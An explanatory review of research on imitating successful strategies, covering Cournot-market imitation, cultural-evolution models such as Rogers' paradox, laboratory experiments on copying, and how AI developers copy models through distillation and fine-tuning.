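|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1,200 to 1,500 | 1,200 to 1,000 | Yes |
| 30 | 40 | 900 to 800 | 900 to 600 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 0 to 300 | 0 to 400 | No |
| 40 | 45 | 0 to −225 | 0 to −200 | No |

In the second row, the firm that raises its output loses 100, but each rival loses 300. Its rivals copy it because it is now the most profitable firm, and all three end up making no profit. In the third row, a firm that cuts its output gains 300, but its rivals gain more, so it goes back to 40. Imitators respond to relative payoffs, and a firm can end up earning more than its rivals by hurting them more than it hurts itself. Economists often call this a spite effect, although the firms need not intend any harm.

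The argument works for any number of identical firms. They all earn the same margin on each unit, so when the price is above cost the largest producer makes the most profit, and when the price is below cost the smallest producer loses the least. Other firms therefore always copy a single firm that experiments by moving toward the competitive output, and never copy one that moves away from it.

This happens only if firms copy competitors in their own market. Suppose there are many separate markets of this kind, with every firm producing 30. A firm that switches to 40 earns 800, while firms in other markets still earn 900. A firm that compares profits across markets has no reason to copy the switch, so the Nash equilibrium survives.

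The result also requires identical costs. Suppose that one of the three firms receives a fixed bonus of 50 per period, equivalent to a lower fixed cost, and its rivals don't know about it. All three start by producing 40 units. If the firm with the bonus cuts its output to 39, it earns 39 plus the bonus, while its rivals earn 40 each. The rivals attribute its higher profit to its lower output and copy it. By repeating this one unit at a time, the firms can reach 23 units each, close to the level that maximises their joint profit. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that even a tiny cost difference makes every common output level stochastically stable if firms can adjust in small enough steps. In their laboratory markets, however, a bonus of this size made no significant difference.

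Some firms may also choose the output that is best for them instead of copying. Schipper (2005) studies markets with both kinds of firm in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*. If one imitator in the example produces 40 and the two other firms respond optimally, those two settle at about 26.7 each. The imitator earns about 1,067 and each optimiser about 711. The imitator stays at 40 because no other firm earns more, and the optimisers cannot do better given that output.

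*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including games over common resources and contests in which people spend money to win a prize. For example, a fishing crew that takes more than its share depletes the stock for everyone but brings home the largest catch, so other crews copy it.

Copying whoever earns the most can also ruin cooperation within a team. In a minimum-effort game, the lowest effort in the team determines what everyone achieves, and each member's own effort reduces their payoff. Suppose members choose an effort of 1 or 2, and each earns the team's lowest effort minus half their own. If everyone chooses 2, each earns 2 − 1 = 1. If one member drops to 1, that person earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the others earn 1 − 1 = 0. The member who dropped to 1 earns less than before but more than the others, so the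 others copy that choice.

*Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) proves that when people see only those they work with, the lowest effort prevails in the long run on any network. This holds for a family of rules that includes imitate the best and proportional imitation. If people sometimes hear about other teams, members of a low-effort team, who earn 0.5, can learn that people elsewhere earn 1 and copy them. High effort then prevails if there are more separate groups than people in the smallest group. With 20 teams of five, for example, five mutations can create one high-effort team for the others to copy, while ending high effort everywhere takes a mutation to low effort in each of the 20 teams.

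## How do models of cultural evolution describe copying the successful?

Cultural evolution is the spread of behaviour, beliefs and techniques through learning from others. Like economists, the anthropologists and biologists who study it have written equations for copying, notably in Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. In their models, individuals can copy others for reasons besides payoffs, and researchers have used some of the models to study whether copying benefits a population at all.

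### Three reasons to copy

Cultural evolution researchers call copying unbiased if people adopt each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the population. Unbiased copying leaves the shares unchanged on average, so change has to come from a bias towards some strategies or some people.

Suppose a farmer is choosing seed. Under payoff-biased transmission, the farmer favours seed that gave other farmers a good harvest. Under conformist transmission, the farmer is more likely to choose the most common seed than the proportion of farmers using it would predict. Under prestige-biased transmission, the farmer uses whatever the most respected farmer uses, regardless of its yield.

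Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009), in *The evolution of social learning rules*, discuss Schlag's proportional rule as a form of payoff bias. Their own version is closer to imitation of success. For conformity, they use a formula from Boyd and Richerson. If 80% of the population uses a strategy, people who copy the majority of three others adopt it about 90% of the time. If 20% uses it, they adopt it about 10% of the time. This rule resembles the popularity weighting in Ellison and Fudenberg's model, but it need not involve payoffs.

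Prestige bias can lead people to copy traits that have nothing to do with success. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, gives the example of Americans who wear a cologne because the basketball player Michael Jordan does.

### The S-shaped curve

Henrich derives the replicator form for two strategies, A and B, from random meetings. Write x for the share of A. Somebody who uses A and meets another A user keeps A. In a mixed meeting, which has probability 2x(1 − x), the observer ends up with A with probability (1 + b)/2, where b measures the bias towards A. The share in the next round is therefore

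x² + 2x(1 − x)(1 + b)/2 = x + b × x(1 − x)

If b is the payoff gap times the copying rate, this is the round-by-round replicator equation. But b can equally stand for the prestige of A's users or the appeal of A itself.

Suppose b is constant, as it might be for a better seed whose yield doesn't depend on how many farmers plant it. When b is small, the ratio x/(1 − x) grows at a rate of about b per round. Going from 1% to 99% raises this ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, whose natural logarithm is about 9.2, so it takes about 9.2/b rounds. With b = 0.1, A takes 24 rounds to get from 1% to 10%, 44 more to reach 90%, and another 24 to reach 99%. A's share over time follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic.

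More than 3,000 studies have looked at how innovations spread, and most of the adoption curves are S-shaped. Henrich uses this shape to argue that people mostly copy. To see what would happen without biased copying, he models people who learn alone. In each round, everybody receives a noisy signal of how much better the innovation is. They adopt the innovation if the signal is above a threshold d and abandon it if the signal is below −d.

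If the signal averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and d is 1, then 31% of non-users adopt the innovation in each round and 7% of users give it up. Starting from zero, the innovation gains 31 percentage points in the first round, 19 in the second and 12 in the third. Growth is fastest at the beginning because that is when the most people have yet to adopt. Henrich calls the result an R-curve. One of the rare real examples is the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors who had little contact with colleagues.

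When people both copy others and learn alone, adoption follows an S-curve only if the copying bias is strong enough. If they copy and learn alone equally often, the strength of the bias, b, must exceed the chance that a private signal is decisive, which is 0.38 in this example. Because S-curves are common and strong biases probably aren't, Henrich concludes that private signals are seldom decisive and that biased copying drives most behavioural change.

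Henrich also finds signs of conformity. Hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of farmers in two Iowa communities, but only six more to reach 99%. A constant bias that fits the last six years would imply that one farmer in about 32,000 was using it at the start, and the communities had far fewer farmers than that. Something held the corn back while it was rare. Henrich's explanation is a bias that rises with the share:

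b(1 − a) + a(2x − 1)

where a is the weight on conformity. If b is 0.15 and a is 0.1, the total bias rises from 0.035 when the innovation is very rare to 0.235 when nearly everyone uses it, which gives a slow start and a quick finish. If a is 0.2, the total is negative below a share of 20%, so the innovation spreads by itself only after something else has brought it that far. Governments and other organisations sometimes pay early adopters for this reason, and practitioners often put the take-off point at 20% to 30%.

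### Other ways to get an S

The argument is weakest in its claim that animals learning on their own don't produce an S-curve. Hoppitt, Kandler and colleagues (2010) show in *The effect of task structure on diffusion dynamics* that they can if a task has several steps. Suppose animals must learn four steps in turn to reach hidden food, and each step takes a day on average. If no animal watches another, 2% have solved the task after one day, 14% after two, 35% after three, 57% after four and 73% after five. This is an S-curve because few animals can learn all four steps early. It flattens into an R-curve if one step is much slower than the others. Hoppitt and colleagues also get an S-curve from a one-step task if the learners fear a new object at first and the fear then fades.

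Differences between people could also produce an S-curve. Henrich tested one version of this idea, in which some people need less evidence than others before they adopt, and still got an R-curve. But if a product's price falls steadily and incomes follow a bell curve, the number of people who can afford it follows an S-curve even if nobody copies anybody. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, find that typical adoption data fit either social learning or differences in people's thresholds for adopting, and that telling the two apart requires further information.

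An S-shaped adoption curve doesn't show that copying was biased towards success. In the simplest contagion model, people adopt an innovation after meeting someone who has it, without comparing anything, and this produces the same logistic curve as success-biased copying.

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, looks for finer differences between the curves by dividing the speed of adoption by x(1 − x). This ratio is constant for the logistic curve. Young proves that under contagion the ratio always falls if some people also hear about the innovation from outside the group, however much people differ. The ratio can rise if people wait for enough others to adopt or for enough evidence that the innovation works. Two curves can look almost identical on a graph while the ratio falls in one and rises in the other.

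By this test, the spread of the Iowa corn doesn't look like simple contagion, because it was too slow at the start. But one would expect a slow start both from conformists and from farmers waiting to see enough good harvests, so it doesn't show which they were. Henrich has separate evidence for conformity from rural Korea, where a government campaign promoted several contraceptive methods equally, and whole villages settled on different ones. He concedes that other mechanisms could cause such clusters.

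### What spreads along with success

People who copy a successful person often also copy traits that didn't contribute to that person's success. The replicator equation gives an exact expression for how fast these traits spread.

Let z_i be any measurable trait of people who use strategy i, such as their age at marriage or whether they paint their barns red. The average of the trait is z̄ = Σ x_i z_i. If the z_i stay fixed, only the shares change, so

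dz̄/dt = Σ z_i x_i(π_i − π̄) = Σ x_i z_i π_i − z̄π̄

The right-hand side is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance. So under the replicator equation, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with payoff. This is the selection part of an equation that George Price published in 1970 for biological evolution. It holds whether or not the trait causes the payoff.

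Suppose that 20% of farmers plant a new seed and earn 4, while the rest earn 3. By chance, 60% of the new-seed farmers have red barns, compared with 20% of the others, so 28% of all barns are red. The covariance between having a red barn and payoff is 0.064. If farmers copy everything about a more successful neighbour, with a probability equal to the payoff gap, the share of red barns rises by this amount in the first round, to 34.4%. It keeps rising until everyone plants the new seed and 60% of barns are red. All farmers then earn the same, so the covariance is zero and the share stops changing.

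If the paint cost each owner 0.1, red barns would still spread at first, because the covariance would still be positive. They would eventually disappear, because farmers with the new seed and plain barns would earn slightly more.

All this depends on people copying whole packages. If farmers copied only the seed, the barn paint wouldn't spread. But copiers often can't tell which parts matter. Henrich cites a study of small farmers in the Netherlands who adopted the practices of prestigious large-scale farmers even when these were plainly unsuitable for a small farm. Developers who copy an AI model for its test scores face the same difficulty.

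If payoffs are constant, the trait can be the payoff itself. The covariance of payoff with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the average payoff never falls. Biologists know a version of this result as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The result fails when a strategy's payoff depends on how many others use it, as in the stag hunt. The payoff to copying can also depend on how many others copy.

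### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, tested the common belief that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must make a species more successful. Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members need to match their behaviour to an environment with two possible states. Some snerdwumps learn the current state for themselves, which takes effort. The others avoid that effort by copying a random member of the previous generation.

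Suppose that everyone starts with a payoff of 1, that the right behaviour adds 1 and the wrong one subtracts 1, and that learning subtracts 0.4. Learners are always right, so they get a payoff of 1.6. Each generation has a 20% chance of a disturbance, after which the two states are equally likely.

A copier's behaviour always goes back to somebody who learned it directly. If p is the share of copiers, that was one generation ago with probability 1 − p, two generations ago with probability p(1 − p), and so on. The behaviour is worth 1 if there has been no disturbance since, and 0 on average if there has. Writing u for the chance of a disturbance and adding up all the possibilities, a copier gains on average

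(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

| Share of copiers | Payoff of learners | Payoff of copiers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| 62.5% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Almost 100% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has fresh information. Copying therefore spreads, and the copied information gets older. The population settles at 62.5% copiers, where copiers and learners earn the same. Everyone then earns 1.6, the same as if nobody copied. Average earnings are higher before the population reaches this point, but each new copier gains by switching and slightly lowers what the other copiers earn.

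This result is called Rogers' paradox because human culture seems to have made people more successful. Rogers argued that if culture helps, the benefit must come from something the model leaves out, and listed four things that snerdwumps don't do: prefer to copy successful individuals, prefer to copy better behaviours, improve what they have copied, and choose between copying and learning for themselves according to how good their information is.

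### Ways out of the paradox

In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a rule that uses the last of these. A critical learner copies first, and learns alone only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. In the example, suppose that everyone uses this rule and notices a failure before it does any harm. The previous generation all ended up with the right behaviour, so copying it works 90% of the time, and only the remaining 10% must learn alone, which lowers their payoff by 0.4. The average payoff is 1.96, well above 1.6. The advantage would be smaller if failures were harmful or hard to recognise.

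Other replies are similar. Kendal and colleagues report models in which average success rises because individuals switch between copying and learning for themselves as conditions require, or because they improve on what they copy, so that knowledge accumulates.

Copying the successful does not by itself raise the average payoff in a stable mixture of pure copiers and pure learners. It gives copiers better information, but this mainly allows more people to copy. As long as some learners remain and their payoff is fixed at 1.6, everyone in a stable mixture must receive 1.6. Kendal and colleagues find such mixtures for payoff-biased copiers too. They predict that when copying rules compete, the rule that can persist with the fewest people learning for themselves will win.

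Conformity can escape the paradox if it eliminates the learners but keeps useful behaviour in the population. Suppose that useful behaviour adds 0.2 to a person's payoff, that learning subtracts 0.05 and copying 0.01, and that each generation 2% of people find that what they copied is out of date. Without learners, unbiased copiers would lose 2% of their useful behaviour every generation until none was left. Conformists who follow the majority of three people make up this loss, because those who meet one badly informed person and two well-informed ones copy the two. By Kendal and colleagues' formulas, about 98% of the conformists keep the useful behaviour, and their average payoff is 1.186, compared with 1.15 for a population of learners. This works only when change is rare. If a catastrophe made everybody's behaviour useless, the conformists would have nothing good to copy until somebody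 started learning again.

When payoffs are noisy, copying the successful can do worse than copying at random. Baldini (2012), in *Success-biased social learning*, finds that success bias tends to favour rare strategies, which is harmful once the best strategy is common. Averaging is one possible cause. If a learner sees four people using one strategy and one person using another, and the two strategies are equally good, the single result beats the average of the other four about half the time. A learner who adopts the strategy with the better average therefore picks the rare one about half the time, although only one person in five was using it.

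## Do people in laboratory games copy those who earn more?

Laboratory experiments can put people in much the same position as the imitators in the models by having them play a game repeatedly for real money and showing them what others did and earned. People do respond to others' payoffs, but they also change strategy when there is nobody to copy, and much of what looks like imitation has other possible explanations.

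### Sixteen players on a lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure the copying rule directly. They recruited 400 biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. A computer arranged each group on a 4×4 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Each group played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds. In each round, players made a single choice that applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

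In 15 of the groups, everyone kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the computer reshuffled the players after every round. Many models of imitation predict more cooperation with fixed neighbours, because cooperators can survive in clusters, but no stable clusters formed. Under both arrangements, about 70% of players cooperated in the first round, and cooperation then declined. The level of cooperation did not differ significantly between the two.

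Traulsen and colleagues compared 5,760 decisions in the fixed groups with the rule "imitate the best". At first, 62% of decisions were consistent with the rule. The inconsistent share, initially 38%, shrank by about 4% of its value each round, to roughly 15% by the end. The 62% overstates how much people copied, because a random choice between two options would also match the rule half the time. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless attributes the 62% to imitation. In their simulations, Traulsen and colleagues assumed that random choices match the rule as often as they break it, which leaves only 24% of decisions as copying at first and about 70% by the end.

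They also fitted the Fermi rule, using the gap between a player's payoff and that of the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. The estimated selection intensity, β, was 1.20 ± 0.25 with payoffs in euros, so players switched with probability 0.77 if that neighbour had earned €1 more and 0.23 if the neighbour had earned €1 less. In separate fits for the two groups, defectors were more reluctant to change. When their payoff equalled the neighbour's, defectors switched 31% of the time and cooperators 53%.

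### Matching without copying

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same 400 players and included the reshuffled groups. About 75% of actions matched what the best-earning neighbour had just done. But defection nearly always earned the most, so players who defected for other reasons also seemed to be imitating.

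Grujić and colleagues estimated how much matching would occur without any copying by keeping each player's choices but assigning everyone random neighbours, 10,000 times. The players had matched their real neighbours only slightly more often than these random ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001 in the fixed groups and 0.028 in the reshuffled ones), so some copying probably occurred, but far less than 75% suggests.

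A rival account is moody conditional cooperation, in which people respond to how many others cooperated and to their own last action, but not to anyone's payoff. In the version that Grujić and colleagues fitted, players who had just cooperated did so again with a probability that rose from 20% when no neighbour had cooperated to 55% when all four had. For players who had just defected, the probability of cooperating fell slightly, from 22% to 14%. Players in the reshuffled groups behaved in the same way, although they faced different neighbours each round, so they can't simply have been repaying particular people.

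The same pattern could also come from people's own experience. Each player in this game earns €0.30 for every neighbour who cooperates, plus €0.40 if the player defects, so both cooperators and defectors earn more when more of their neighbours cooperate. People who repeat whatever has just paid them well will therefore keep cooperating, or keep defecting, more often when many neighbours cooperate. They need not care about others' behaviour or know what anyone else earned.

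Psychologists and computer scientists call this kind of trial-and-error learning "reinforcement learning". *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) simulated moody players who adjusted their behaviour according to various rules. Only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental results. People could therefore have been learning this way, but untested rules might fit equally well.

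Suppose a cooperator with one cooperative neighbour earns €0.30, sees a defector earn €1.30, and defects in the next round. The player may have copied the defector's success, retaliated against the three neighbours who defected, or given up on a choice that paid badly. The decision looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change what people can see or whom they play with:

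| Change to the experiment | Copying high earners | Conditional cooperation | Learning from one's own payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide other people's payoffs | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Hide other people's choices | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Replace the others with computers that choose at random | May continue | Should weaken if it rests on fairness | Continues |

Choices are hard to hide in the lattice game, because players who know the rules can work out from their own payoff how many neighbours cooperated.

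People might also match others because they enjoy agreeing with them. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* describes a test for this. Copying and enjoying agreement would both lead people to repeat a choice others have made, even after it loses them money. But only enjoying agreement would lead people to develop a preference for unrelated cues that tend to appear when they side with the majority.

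### Switching with nobody to copy

Some switches in the lattice experiment cannot have been copying, because all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player. Cooperators switched in 28% of these situations and defectors in 25%, though the figure for cooperators is based on only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors. Grujić and colleagues estimate that the rate of this spontaneous switching fell from 45% to 49% at the start to around 14% by the last round.

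These rates are far above those in most theoretical models. For a group of 16, the approximation that treats mutations as rare requires fewer than about one mutation in 44 revisions. Models with frequent experimentation therefore describe these groups better. Frequent switching also explains why fixed neighbours made no difference, since it breaks up clusters of cooperators before they can grow. Grujić and colleagues found the same thing in simulations of a 100×100 lattice, so the small size of the groups probably doesn't explain the result.

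Spontaneous switching need not be random. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns €1.20 and can earn €1.60 by defecting, so they have a good reason to switch even with no defector to copy. The design may also have encouraged experimentation. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, simulated the game and found that, over 25 rounds, players earned more on average with some random switching than without it. They suggest that people might switch less in games where switching doesn't raise their earnings.

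People may also experiment less when they can learn from others' experiments. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that people in several studies explored less in groups, although the evidence overall is mixed. The 25% switching rate was measured in one game with one group of students, which is too little evidence to treat it as a constant of human behaviour.

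### Hiding other people's payoffs

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested directly whether seeing other people's payoffs matters. They had 144 people play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds on the same kind of 4×4 lattice. Everyone saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw what their neighbours earned. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel had found no sign of imitation. It compared people who saw each neighbour's payoff with people who saw the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, so both groups could copy whichever choice was earning more.

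Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% whether or not players saw payoffs. The difference appeared in who switched. These are the probabilities of switching according to the fitted model:

| Neighbours' payoffs compared with the player's | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 24% | 18% |
| Equal | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points higher | 35% | 44% |

Even when payoffs were hidden, people who had earned less than their neighbours switched more often. Copying high earners can't explain this, but conditional cooperation or a response to one's own low payoff can. Showing the payoffs made the link between low relative earnings and switching more than twice as strong, and the increase is the evidence for imitation. Without the hidden-payoff condition, the whole link would have been attributed to copying.

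The very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. They come from a statistical model that treats every decision as independent, but the 16 people in a session influence one another, and there were only nine sessions. Grujić and Lenaerts also acknowledge that seeing a neighbour earn more may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction.

Multiplying β by the largest possible payoff gap removes the units of payoff and allows a rough comparison of selection intensities. Traulsen and colleagues' separate estimates become 1.1 for cooperators and 1.6 for defectors, and Grujić and Lenaerts' estimates become about 1.5 with payoffs shown and 0.6 with payoffs hidden. Grujić and colleagues' 2012 estimates of 0.15 and 0.17 can't be converted because the paper does not state the unit. When β × gap is 1.5, the Fermi rule gives only 15% less net copying than exact proportionality would. In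 games like these, the choice between the two rules therefore matters less than the frequent switching that neither explains.

### Watching rivals or counterparts

In a prisoner's dilemma, copying high earners and learning from one's own payoffs both tend to lead to defection. Markets are a better test of imitation because the theory of Cournot imitation predicts that firms will compete much harder if they copy direct rivals than if they copy firms in other markets.

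The early evidence was mixed. Experiments by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) and by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) supported the prediction that copying rivals leads to fierce competition. But Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) found that players in their Cournot market were "rather reluctant to imitate".

In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) varied whom people could observe. They divided 162 people into populations of nine, with three people in each of three roles. In each of 60 rounds, the computer formed new groups of three, with one person from each role. Everyone chose one of five actions, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40 units. The players weren't told that the game represented a market, only that their payoff depended on their group's three choices under a rule that would not change.

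After each round, some players saw what their two rivals had chosen and earned, some saw the same information about their counterparts (the people with the same role in other groups), and some saw both. Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated players who imitated the best 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The table shows average profits in the second half of the game:

| Whom players observed | Long-run prediction | Simulation | Laboratory |
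|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 0 | 205 | 605 |
| Rivals and counterparts | Between 0 and 900 | 591 | 691 |
| Counterparts | 900 | 855 | 805 |

Profits in the laboratory followed the predicted order, and the differences were statistically significant but much smaller than in the simulation. In the published version, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) conclude that the conflicting predictions of earlier imitation models come mainly from whom people observe, and less from how they copy.

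The 805 is weak evidence about imitation by itself, because people choosing among the five actions with equal probability would have earned about 855 on average. The drop to 605 among those who watched their rivals is stronger evidence. Everyone saw their own payoffs, so learning from those alone would not produce a difference between the treatments. Retaliation is an unlikely explanation, because players met new, anonymous rivals each round. The information about other people must have caused the drop.

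Individual choices also suggest copying. In 58% of decisions, players either adopted the most successful action they had just seen or kept their own, compared with 35% in simulations of random choice. But players also experimented a great deal, as they did in the lattice experiment. Depending on the treatment, 27% to 42% of choices were actions the player had not seen anyone use in the previous round.

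Players who changed their action were more likely to switch to the most successful action when the payoff gap was larger. For each additional 100 points, the chance rose by 5.5 percentage points among those who watched rivals and by 2.5 among those who watched counterparts. A player's own payoff had little separate effect, as pairwise proportional imitation predicts. These effects remained when Apesteguia and colleagues accounted for how much each action had earned the player in the past, but the regressions explained less than 10% of the variation in these choices.

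People copied rivals more readily than counterparts. This is surprising because the players did not know that all roles had the same payoffs, so the success of a counterpart, who had the same role, should have been the better guide. Apesteguia and colleagues speculate that evolution may have inclined people to imitate their direct competitors because doing so keeps them from falling behind.

Players varied widely around these averages. About 10% made choices that fitted "imitate the best" more than 80% of the time, while others fitted it no better than chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, 39 of the 54 people who had watched their rivals said the rivals' payoffs had influenced them. Other players said they chose at random, looked for patterns or deliberately did the opposite of what others did.

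### Learning without copying

Public goods games raise the same problem of interpretation. Contributions often start high and then decline, either because players are disappointed with people who contribute little, as conditional cooperation implies, or because they learn that contributing costs them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, point out that experimenters usually show people both their groupmates' decisions and their own payoffs, which makes it impossible to tell these explanations apart. They separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland and concluded that learning from one's own payoffs matters more.

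*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people also learned to choose what earned them the most when their groupmates were computers that played at random. The computers did not learn and had no sense of fairness, so neither copying success nor reciprocity can explain this. It follows that contributions can decline without imitation, but not that people ignore useful information about others when they have it.

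### Learning whom to copy

In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) report six experiments with 1,941 people, which tested whether people learn from their own rewards when to follow others. One experiment, with 244 participants, concerned copying the successful. Participants chose repeatedly between two colours and saw the average reward other people had received from each. The colour that had rewarded others more was the better choice for one group of participants and the worse choice for the other.

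Everyone then chose between two new colours that were equally good. On the first choice, about 97% of the first group picked the colour that had paid others more, compared with about 34% of the second group. The difference can't come from a habit of choosing a particular colour, because the colours were new, or from reciprocity, because participants' choices did not affect anyone else's payoff. Participants had learned whether other people's success was a useful guide.

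In another experiment, 362 people saw both how popular each option was and how much it paid others, but only one of these cues predicted their own rewards. When the two cues later pointed to different options, people tended to follow the cue that had predicted their rewards. Across the six experiments, a model in which people learn how much weight to give each cue predicted choices better than models in which everyone follows a fixed copying rule.

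Schultner and colleagues designed these tasks to test a theory, and the cues were much more consistent than most cues in everyday life. But the results offer one explanation for why people differed in the market experiment. In the simulations, people who start out identical can come to rely on others to different degrees because chance gives them different rewards. For such people, the selection intensity in the Fermi rule would rise when copying high earners brings rewards and fall when it doesn't, rather than stay fixed.

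## Do AI developers copy the models that score best, and what spreads with them?

AI developers can see more of one another's results than most imitators can. They test their models on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and public leaderboards rank the models by score. A developer whose model has fallen behind can try to copy a better one.

### How developers copy

One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student behaves like the teacher. The developer only has to send the teacher many questions and keep the answers, so it doesn't need access to the teacher's internals. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does to make Gemini Flash. Distillation can speed up or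 replace some stages of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can then download an exact copy and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose).

Developers also adopt one another's methods from published papers and from researchers who bring unpublished know-how with them when they change jobs. Toner says a valuable method may fit into a single sentence. Methods that spread this way leave few public traces, so most of the evidence concerns distillation and fine-tuning.

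### Accusations of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
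| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

By this account, all three laboratories concentrated on the abilities that most distinguished Claude from other models.

OpenAI and Google made similar statements that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported that attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models had increased over the previous year.

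In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's new model. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

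Chen and Zhang (2026) asked Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June, for comment but had received none when they published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told them that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

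American companies distil their rivals' models too. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

The exchange counts come from Anthropic and measure attempts to copy, not how much the copying helped. Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This comparison is weak evidence, because DeepSeek could have distilled other companies' models instead, as OpenAI alleges.

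### Families of models

Fine-tuning is better documented, because Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lists which models many fine-tuned models were made from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used data on 1.86 million models to draw family trees. The ten largest families grew along S-curves. As with hybrid corn, this shape doesn't show that developers chose the best model to copy.

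In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) report that 0.0015% of models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads. They evaluated more than 2,000 models from four families to test whether the most popular models are the best, and in every family they found little-used fine-tunes that beat the popular versions. In one Llama family, the popular version solved 83.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a rarely downloaded one solved 96.0%. Picking the best of hundreds of models probably exaggerates some of the smaller gains, but luck can hardly explain a gain this large.

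More than 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of what they were good at. Downloads measure use rather than imitation, but developers looking for a model to fine-tune lack the same information.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tracked model downloads from 2020 to 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost download share, first to independent developers and online communities and later to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A growing group of intermediaries now compresses or adapts well-known models for others to use.

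New abilities seldom enter a family through fine-tuning. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, traced models that handle both images and text. Only 0.2% of the fine-tunes of text-generation models had this ability, and 94.5% of the fine-tuned models that had it came from a parent that already did. About 60% of all image-and-text models had no recorded parent, though some of those records may be incomplete. The pattern fits pure copying, which can spread a trait but not introduce it. When one image-and-text model was recorded as a fine-tune of another, the parent was one of the same three models in 48.9% of cases.

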